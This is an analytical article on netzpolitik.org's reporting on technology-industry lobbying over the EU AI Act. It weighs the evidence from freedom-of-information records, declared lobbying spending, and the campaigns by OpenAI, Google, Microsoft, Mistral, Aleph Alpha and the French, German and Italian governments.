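# netzpolitik.org's reporting on industry lobbying over the EU AI Act

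## The news site, its Brussels correspondent and the law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Throughout this process, technology companies and their associations tried to change its wording. The German digital rights news site netzpolitik.org is among the media that followed those efforts.

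### netzpolitik.org

Markus Beckedahl founded netzpolitik.org as a blog in 2002 and led it until 2022, when Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang became joint editors-in-chief. The site covers surveillance, data protection, open source software and net neutrality, mostly in German. Many Germans first heard of it in 2015, after it published the domestic intelligence agency's internal plans for monitoring social networks. The federal prosecutor general opened a treason investigation against Beckedahl and a colleague, Andre Meister. The justice minister forced the prosecutor into retirement that August, and the investigation was dropped.

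Readers pay for most of the site's work. In an interview with the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2016), Beckedahl said that four fifths of its income came from donations and one fifth from advertising and job notices, and that it would refuse money from the state. The site still depends on appeals. In November 2026 it used a banner above Turki's *Big Tech zahlt immer weniger Steuern* (2026), an article on the falling tax payments of large technology firms, to ask for another €443,407. It also publishes monthly reports on its income and spending, though the one for August 2022 came out only in December. These are listed in *Schlagwort: Warum netzpolitik.org*, its index of articles about itself, along with a fundraising call in which the staff write that they "fight" for digital rights and freedoms.

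Netzpolitik.org is a participant in the debate with a declared position. Technology companies and ministries have little financial hold over it, but its donors give because they share its cause, and few would pay for reporting that found a lobbying campaign harmless. This bias is most likely to affect which stories the staff pick, which critics they call for comment and how strongly they word headlines. It is less likely to affect whether a quoted document is real, because the site often publishes the document too and anyone can compare. It therefore helps to judge the documents separately from the site's reporting on them.

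### Alexander Fanta

Alexander Fanta was the site's EU correspondent during the first two years of the AI Act's passage. *Alexander Fanta*, a short profile by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the German Greens' political foundation, lists his subjects as digital policy and lobbying by tech companies. His author page includes both news reports and opinion, such as a commentary telling Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to finally take American mass surveillance seriously.

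Before that he spent six years at the Austrian Press Agency and, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *Alexander Fanta*, held a Google Digital News fellowship at the Reuters Institute in Oxford. According to Nieman Reports' *Alexander Fanta*, he later co-wrote *Google, the media patron*, a study published in 2020 by the Otto Brenner Stiftung, a foundation of the trade union IG Metall. He and Ingo Dachwitz, also of netzpolitik.org, examined the grants and partnerships through which Google supports news publishers, some of which report on the laws that Google wants changed.

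Much of Fanta's work began with requests for official documents. In the most famous request, which was unrelated to technology, he asked the Commission for the text messages that von der Leyen had exchanged with the head of Pfizer about a vaccine contract, and complained when it refused. That complaint set off the "Pfizergate" affair, according to his speaker profile at Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists. In May 2025, in a case brought by the New York Times, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal.

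Fanta left netzpolitik.org around the start of September 2023. The newest entry on his author page there, *Alexander Fanta*, is a review of calendar week 35 with a goodbye in its headline, and the entries below it cover events from that spring and summer. He had joined Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, by 1 June 2024, when he spoke for it at a session listed in the Dataharvest programme as *FOI journalists in Europe unite* (2024). Negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, after he had left, so the site's later reports on the law need their bylines checked before they are credited to him.

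### What lobbying evidence can prove

An EU regulation of 2001 gives citizens and residents a right of access to documents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. A reporter can use it to request the minutes of a meeting or the position paper that a company sent to an official. Such a paper is good evidence of what the company wanted and when, but it does not show that the official did as the company asked. Gaps in the released files prove little in either direction, and a missing record does not show that no contact took place. According to a Dataharvest session description, journalists have faced long delays under von der Leyen, and one of the investigations on Fanta's author page concerns the Commission's mass deletion of emails.

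Leaks reveal documents that an institution would have refused to release, such as drafts and notes from closed negotiations. But the source chooses which document to leak and when, and often has a stake in the negotiation. A draft may also be out of date by the time it is published.

*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), a study for the campaign group LobbyControl, opens with an email that Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, sent to a Danish official in March 2026. Ruby had heard that the member states were withdrawing parts of a Commission proposal to loosen EU digital rules, and asked whether there was time to talk. The email shows that Meta knew early about a change in closed talks. About seven months later the member states backed far-reaching deregulation after all, and Duffy finds many of the industry's messages in their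 text. The resemblance is a reason to suspect influence, but the governments may have wanted those changes for their own reasons, and the email does not show whether lobbying changed their position.

Meeting records give names, dates and a subject line. Citing a Financial Times count based on such records, Andersen (2026) reports in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* that Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company. These counts measure access, but they don't show what anyone said, and they leave out unrecorded conversations.

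The Transparency Register is the EU's public list in which lobbyists declare their spending, staff and interests. It held more than 17,000 organisations in spring 2026, according to Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), written for Transparency International EU. The organisations fill in their own entries. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, complains in *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) that registration is not a legal obligation, that false entries bring no effective penalty and that the data are poor. Some influence also comes from funding other organisations. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group on multinational companies, describes think tanks that take technology firms' money and largely support their positions. SOMO accepts that each think tank may believe its own analysis, which is part of why such funding is hard to weigh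 as evidence.

Scholars use the same sources as journalists. In *Platform lobbying*, a study of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) combined freedom-of-information requests, the register and reports by watchdog groups. An academic article and a news report that both rely on one watchdog's figures do not independently confirm them.

### From €97 million to €151 million

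The figures journalists quote most often for the technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying are €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. All three come from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. netzpolitik.org hosts a copy of the first study, *The Lobby Network* (2021).

Firms declare a range to the register rather than an exact sum. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gives the rule for adding up these ranges, which is to take the bottom of each one, or the middle for the lowest band (zero to €9,999). Apple's range at the time of the first study was €3.5 million to €3.75 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, so it counted as €3.5 million. A small association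 in the lowest band counts as about €5,000. The rule errs on the low side, since Apple could have spent up to €250,000 (7 per cent) more without changing the total.

Part of the growth comes from an increase in the number of lobbying organisations. The 2023 total covers 651 companies and associations, and the 2025 total covers 733 (TechCentral.ie, 2025), a rise of about 13 per cent. The average declaration rose by about 19 per cent, from roughly €174,000 to €206,000. Together, these increases account for the 33.6 per cent rise in the headlines. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, that the ten biggest spenders' total rose from €40 million to €49 million. None of these sums is adjusted for inflation.

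Many outlets reported the 2025 figure, and all their reports trace back to one study. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) names the two groups behind it, gives the register as their source and dates publication to 29 October. Some secondhand reports contain errors. TechCentral.ie credits the analysis to Politico before it mentions the two groups, and AppleInsider gives the 2023 total as €131 million alongside a rise of 33.6 per cent, which fits only €113 million.

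netzpolitik.org covered the study too, on the evidence of its own index. *Schlagwort: corporate europe observatory*, the site's list of articles on that group, has at its top the headline "Big Tech steckt so viel Geld in EU-Lobbyarbeit wie noch nie" (more money in EU lobbying than ever), with a summary that credits a joint analysis by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. The entry shows neither a date nor a sum. The list runs from newest to oldest, however, and the next entry down concerns a study of AI standards from January 2025, so the article almost certainly deals with the €151 million.

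None of this money can be assigned to the AI Act, because each firm declares a single total for all its EU lobbying. The first figure largely predates the proposal (Apple's €3.5 million was its budget for 2020), and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) linked the surge to two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. By 2025 AI had become the most lobbied topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) gives the count behind this ranking, with AI coming up in 58 of the 146 meetings that large technology firms held with the Commission in the first half of the year. That 40 per cent share cannot be applied to the €151 million to estimate spending on AI, because a meeting can cover several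 subjects and costs a small part of a lobbying budget, and the 733 organisations include hundreds that had no part in those meetings. Lobbying on AI also covers more than the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) puts the technology sector's lobbying spending at €73 million. This figure is lower because the report counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million each, not because spending halved.

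### The AI Act

The law sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and systems that exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people. A system is classed as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, grading exams, checking creditworthiness or policing. Its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must then manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other software, such as spam filters, faces hardly any new rules. Compliance costs much more for high-risk systems, so companies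 have good reason to argue about which systems belong in that class.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, agreed its version on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own on 14 June 2023. Representatives of both then negotiated the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Lobbyists had different people to persuade at each step, and outsiders could see least of the trilogues. In an interview listed on Fanta's author page, Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official who won a court case against the Council over its secrecy, told netzpolitik.org that secret negotiations weaken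 the EU's democratic principles.

The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, did not fit foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can build into many different applications. The draft's rules depended almost entirely on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider had in mind and described in its instructions and advertising. A program for ranking job applicants has such a purpose, but a language model that can rank applicants, write advertisements and summarise court files has no particular one, so it was unclear whether the draft treated it as high-risk. If a company turned the model into a hiring tool, the duties would have fallen on that company, even though it could neither inspect the training data nor change how the model worked. The model's developer could do both but might have had no duties under the draft.

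The final law has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI), the legal term that covers foundation models. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for safety and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's proposal, published nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, contained none of these rules.

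## 2021 to June 2023: US technology companies and general-purpose AI

The 2021 draft left open who would be responsible for a general-purpose model. Over the next two years, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several business associations all pressed EU officials to place the duties on whoever put such a model to a risky use, not on the company that made it. Most of the evidence comes from documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory and the American magazine TIME, not by netzpolitik.org.

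### What netzpolitik.org published

The site treated the AI Act mainly as a question of surveillance and state power. In autumn 2021 Fanta, Köver and Dinges discussed facial recognition, predictive policing and opaque algorithms in a podcast episode on a European Parliament resolution calling for stricter AI rules. The site's keyword list on artificial intelligence, which runs from about October 2021 to mid-2022, also includes an article comparing the AI Act with a proposed American law. Another article covers the German government's criticisms of the draft and its wish for a public database of the AI systems that authorities use. Nothing on the list concerns lobbying by companies.

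Fanta's author page, *Alexander Fanta*, also lists no article on AI Act lobbying between mid-2022 and his departure in 2023. The only piece there on AI legislation covers a Commission plan to make it easier to sue over damage caused by AI systems. The closest to the subject is a summer 2023 article on Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament. According to the page's summary, Voss wrote digital laws while advising the digital industry on the side, and transparency groups wanted the practice to end. Voss was his party group's negotiator on the AI Act, but the summary does not mention that law.

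Neither list would include an article that one of Fanta's colleagues wrote between mid-2022 and June 2023, so netzpolitik.org may have reported the findings below, though it did not make them.

### General-purpose models enter the draft

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, found in the minutes of Council meetings that the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, because its draft regulated only high-risk uses. The Council introduced the subject in a draft of November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose systems. These were lighter than the duties for high-risk systems, and makers would have checked their own compliance. The Commission came to accept the idea, but the minutes show that some governments wanted the law to leave out general-purpose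 AI altogether.

Google objected in public and in private. At a Politico conference it sponsored in April 2022, Google vice president Marian Croak said the law had to distinguish better between "users, deployers and providers". In a paper for the Commission dated 11 July, the company wrote that general-purpose systems are not themselves high-risk and that rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech government, the next to chair the Council, that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI. DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, wanted companies to be free to divide the responsibilities by contract.

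Microsoft has since described its aim in similar terms. In the German parliament's lobby register, the company's German subsidiary says it sought a sensible division of regulatory responsibilities along the AI "technology stack", the layers of technology that make up a finished product (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024).

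Companies in this dispute often used "deployer" to mean a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, but the AI Act treats such a firm as the product's provider.

### Parliament's text of June 2023

The groups in the European Parliament at first disagreed widely over general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, the Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original makers to follow only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) also wanted rules on risk management, data governance and transparency, while the right-wing ECR group wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such.

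The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question more urgent. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to class systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk.

The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June dropped that idea and gave foundation models their own article, 28b. It defined them separately from general-purpose AI, although, as Muller noted in an expert statement to the German Bundestag, people were still debating where the difference lay. Under Article 28b, the maker of a foundation model had to:

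- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts;
- examine its training data for bias and use only suitable sources;
- test the model throughout its life and limit its energy use;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on it;
- register the model in an EU database.

Makers of generative models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. All these duties applied however customers used the model.

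### Who would have to correct a biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks CVs from a small software company, which built it on a large AI lab's language model. Some months later, the employer notices that applicants with Turkish names rank below others with the same qualifications. The program counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and the dispute was about who should do the work needed to meet the high-risk requirements.

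| Task | The firms' proposal | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The vendor tests the program. The lab has no legal duty to test the model. | The vendor tests the program, and the lab tests the model. |
| Documentation | The vendor writes it, with whatever information the lab agrees to supply. | The vendor documents the program. The lab documents the model and must give the vendor usable instructions. |
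| Correction | The vendor corrects the program or withdraws it. | The vendor corrects the program. The lab must look for bias in its training data and reduce foreseeable risks in the model. |

In either case, the employer would have had to follow the vendor's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the rankings. Parliament also wanted the employer to consult workers' representatives and assess the program's effect on fundamental rights.

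Parliament's text thus added duties for the lab without removing any of the vendor's. This matters because the vendor can delete names from the CVs, reword its instructions to the model or switch to another lab, but if the bias comes from the training data, only the lab can remove the cause.

The firms replied that a maker cannot foresee every use. Microsoft argued in its letter to the Czech government that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. This is partly right, because training data must represent the people on whom the system will be used, and accuracy depends on the task. A lab that does not know its model will be used to select nurses in Portugal cannot show that its data represent the applicants.

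This is a good argument against the Greens' and the Left's proposal, which would have put the full high-risk duties on every general-purpose model. It is weaker against Article 28b, because a lab can check its data for ethnic bias and write documentation without knowing who will buy the vendor's program. The article did require the lab to anticipate "foreseeable" risks, which leaves room for dispute about unusual uses, but ranking job applicants is an obvious use.

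### The report of February 2023

Schyns used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents from the Commission and, through Sweden's representation in Brussels, from the Council. (The report calls the Council the "Council of Europe", which is a separate human rights organisation.) She also interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and analysed the lobbying meetings that members of the European Parliament had declared. Google and Meta did not answer her questions, and Microsoft said it could not comment.

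Direct pressure is the best documented of the channels she describes. Besides Google's paper, the files include an email that Microsoft sent five days after the Commission published its proposal. In it, Microsoft asked for a meeting about "the right balance" and Europe's position relative to the US and China. According to minutes from October 2021, Facebook told the office of Commissioner Thierry Breton that it was in touch with member states and members of Parliament about the law.

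By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had declared 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of them, and academics and civil society for a quarter. Google had the most meetings (28), but the consumer organisation BEUC had 18, more than Microsoft (14) or Meta (10). The German manufacturers Siemens and Bosch were also in the top ten. The true numbers are higher, because only the members leading negotiations on a law had to declare their meetings, and their assistants did not.

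The evidence for covert lobbying is thinner. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft helped create, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its small member firms to sign. His organisation advised against it because exempting the model makers would leave small firms with the costs. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It said it had agreed its positions with its start-up associations and that the rules would also apply to many European start-ups. Schyns uses the phrase "covert misleading ways" as a heading, but it comes from a complaint by three members of Parliament about lobbying on a different law, the Digital Services Act.

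Most of her material on experts funded by technology companies concerns the years before the proposal. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018. Nearly half of its 52 members represented businesses, and nine of its academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology firms. One of them, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe and also worked at CEPS, a think tank that later led a study for the Commission's impact assessment. Renda saw no conflict of interest. These ties may have affected the original draft, but they cannot explain why the Council changed its approach to general-purpose AI in 2022.

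In September 2022, the US government sent the Czech presidency a non-paper, an unofficial position document. In it, the government warned that imposing risk-management duties on all makers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had used similar words two months earlier. The similarity suggests that Google and US officials shared arguments, but Schyns produces no document in which a company asked for the non-paper or helped write it.

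She links these efforts to three features of the Council's text of December 2022:

- **The definition of AI** became narrower. Joanna Bryson, a professor who studies AI, said that Google had long argued for this.
- **Law enforcement and national security** gained exemptions. Governments run the police and the intelligence services and had their own reasons to want these, and none of the company documents that Schyns quotes asks for them.
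- **General-purpose AI** was put off. The Council asked the Commission to study the matter and set the rules later, at least a year and a half on.

The delay was the clearest aim of the companies' lobbying. Even on this, the lobbyists had allies from the start, since some governments opposed any rules for general-purpose AI and the Commission had first thought them unnecessary. Schyns acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked, and writes only that it "certainly appears" to have had the desired effect. Corporate Europe Observatory's website summary, *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), states without this caution that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results".

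The success did not last. Schyns thought the negotiations were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI, but four months later Parliament voted for Article 28b, and the final law has a chapter on the subject.

### OpenAI's white paper

On 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament's vote, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME obtained records of OpenAI's contacts with the EU through freedom-of-information requests and published the paper in full. Fanta's author page covers these weeks but lists no article about it.

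Three OpenAI employees had first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. OpenAI developed this point in the paper, writing that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could put its capabilities to high-risk uses. The company also described its safeguards, such as a ban on generating images of specific people, and called its approach "industry-leading".

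OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked for permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new assessment. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, so that a system that drafts job descriptions would not face the same rules as one that ranks applicants.

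Parliament's text did not include the amendment on human-looking output. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions largely gave OpenAI what it wanted on hiring and education. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a lot since then.

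The sequence of events fits successful lobbying, but it does not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google, Microsoft and members of Parliament such as Voss had also argued against a blanket high-risk label. OpenAI's models would still have been regulated under Article 28b. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported making foundation models a separate category. That position is compatible with its 2022 paper, which had objected to the high-risk label, but it does not show that OpenAI accepted every duty in Article 28b. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but later said it had no plans to leave.

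## June 2023 to 2024: Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the push by France, Germany and Italy

When the trilogues began in June 2023, Parliament wanted duties for every maker of a foundation model, and the largest American companies wanted many of those duties removed. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed any statutory duties on such models. Two young European companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for much the same position.

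netzpolitik.org described the three governments' push after the deal of December 2023, in Maximilian Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. Lobbying watchdogs, trade journalists and official records document the earlier steps.

### The American companies

Sam Altman toured European capitals in May 2023. He told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Vranken, a Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner, writes in the opinion piece *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day. Pichai and one of them, Thierry Breton, announced a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the time until the law took effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, visited the Commission a month later.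 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) dates the start of this lobbying offensive to Parliament's vote in June, but Altman made his remarks three weeks earlier.

During the trilogues the companies sent proposed wording to the member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their papers from the Swedish government. Meta's paper was 134 pages long. In it, Meta copied the negotiators' four-column table, which shows the three institutions' versions side by side, and put "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the agreed text. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's but still wanted changes.

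In October the negotiators discussed a scheme with several tiers, the strictest for "very capable" models. The press reported this on 17 October, but Microsoft had already asked for a focus on "the most capable category" in a paper dated 13 October. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a clear sign of inside knowledge. The suspicion is reasonable, but Google had proposed a similar focus in early September, so Microsoft could have arrived at its wording without a leak. Google asked the negotiators to reject the new top tier.

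### How the watchdogs counted meetings

According to Vranken, 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament declared in 2023 were with industry (66 per cent), as were 84 of the 97 held by senior Commission officials (86 per cent). Critics of the lobbying quote these two shares most. Of the other Commission meetings, twelve were with civil society and one was with academics.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for Parliament use data that Parltrack, which collects parliamentary records, gathered on 12 October 2023. The group counted a meeting if its title or related file mentioned AI in any language, and used public information to classify the lobbyists. "Industry" covers trade associations and companies of every kind, including European manufacturers. The group later put the Commission share for 2023 at 78 per cent without explaining the change. The first count ended before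 the year did, which may explain the difference.

These figures are of little use for understanding the three governments' push. Members of Parliament held 225 of their 277 meetings before the June vote, when they were still writing the text that the companies later opposed. Neither count includes meetings with national ministers, whom Mistral and Aleph Alpha had the best chance of persuading.

### Mistral

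Mistral began in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, with fewer than two dozen employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act.

Mistral's best-connected lobbyist was Cédric O. He advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as state secretary for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder of Mistral and a shareholder through his consulting firm, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of a French parliamentary inquiry gave these dates when O testified in May 2026 (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

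As state secretary, O had said in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. A year later he wrote that Parliament's rules for foundation models would effectively ban European language models. He and two others also started an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs. According to Vranken, he ran Mistral's relations with the EU from an office the company opened in Brussels that summer.

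France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and French senators criticised his conflict of interest. The group credits him with an outsized role in forming the French position, but it cites no specific conversation between O and a minister. It does cite a remark by Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could say something one week and see the state announce a measure based on it the next. The remark is good evidence of access and of what Polu believed, but he does not identify the measure in it.

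In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Brad Smith said the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) concluded in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the talks coincided with Mistral's campaign for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

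The overlap is a reason to ask that question, but it is not enough to settle it. In October Microsoft had asked for rules on only the most capable models, which would have covered its partner OpenAI and spared most smaller firms. The three governments' November paper would have spared OpenAI as well. Microsoft stood to gain from this, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and nobody has produced a document showing that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

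### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, which built language models for companies and public authorities, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The company first entered the German parliament's lobby register on 17 August, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

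The content of Aleph Alpha's lobbying is better documented than that of Mistral's. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted the law should regulate applications of AI models and not the models themselves. The German government later took the same position. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

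After the negotiators had settled the law, Andrulis called the result "fine" and credited "a lot of work" for improvements "on the finish line". He seems to claim some credit for the lobbying, although he does not say whose work he meant or which passages had improved. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, found the law perfectly manageable.

### The non-paper of November 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council, had backed the tiered scheme. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed it, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the dispute. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the largest German and French employers' and industry associations, BDI and MEDEF, also wrote to the negotiators on 17 November opposing tiered rules.

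Journalists obtained a joint non-paper by the three governments a day or two later. It rejected statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Table.Media. "Mandatory" meant only that every developer would have had to take part. Developers would have had to publish model cards, short descriptions of a model's workings, abilities and limits. A public body could have checked the cards, but Euractiv's report, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023), stresses that there would have been no penalties at first.

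The governments argued that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported them, repeating Microsoft's earlier point that a model's maker cannot foresee all its uses. It added that models change so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date, whereas developers and officials could revise a code.

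The second point is a reason to keep technical detail out of a law, but the law can still require a company to test its model. Legislators can leave the method to a code of practice, which is roughly what they did in the end.

The economic argument was that heavy duties would crush European developers before they could compete. About 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, according to a motion by the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, then the main opposition group in the German parliament. Article 28b of Parliament's text applied to a company of twenty people as well as to Google, so the start-ups had a fair complaint against it. Their complaint against the tiered scheme was weaker, because The Future Society, a think tank, expected the top tier to cover about ten providers. Corporate Europe Observatory gives Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as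 examples.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubted that Europe would produce many rivals to these firms. He thought European companies were far more likely to build applications on American models. In that case, the non-paper, meant to help a handful of European developers, would have left many European businesses dependent on whatever information American developers chose to publish.

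German business was also divided. The DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, wanted an approach that neither overregulated developers nor released them from all responsibility. It also said that a voluntary G7 code should not replace transparency duties. Other critics pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Altman on 17 November. Fortune's *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quoted the conclusion: "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders."

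### The December deal and netzpolitik.org's report

The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties, and the last round of talks opened on 6 December. Henning wrote that some observers had feared the three governments' demands would block an agreement, but that the negotiators apparently settled the rules on foundation models at their first sitting. The final wording was not yet public. A press briefing on 7 December (Science Media Center, 2023) also mentions media reports of an agreement on these models while the talks were still going on.

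Henning's article mainly covers the second sitting, on bans and police powers. It does not name Mistral or Aleph Alpha or discuss company lobbying. Its main evidence is a list of changes the Council demanded at that sitting, which netzpolitik.org published in full. The governments wanted to let authorities use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion where these had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They also wanted to limit the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and schools. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, told netzpolitik.org that member states apparently wanted to promote "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable.

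The list records the Council's demands during the talks, not the outcome. According to the first reports Henning cites, Parliament won on biometric sorting and the Council won on emotion recognition.

Germany and France held out until the last days before the member states' vote. Wissing dropped his opposition at the end of January 2024, saying he had campaigned "until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules", according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv that Germany's support tipped the balance against France. All the member states approved the text on 2 February, Parliament approved it in March, and the Council gave final approval in May.

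### Parliament's text, the non-paper and the final law

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Law as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for all foundation models; for generative models, also a summary of copyrighted training data | Model cards | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model and a summary of training data, with some exemptions for open-source models |
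| Risk assessment | Every developer identifies and reduces foreseeable risks, with independent experts | No statutory duty | Only developers of models with "systemic risk" test them and reduce the risks; outside experts are optional |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover | No penalties at first | Commission supervision, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

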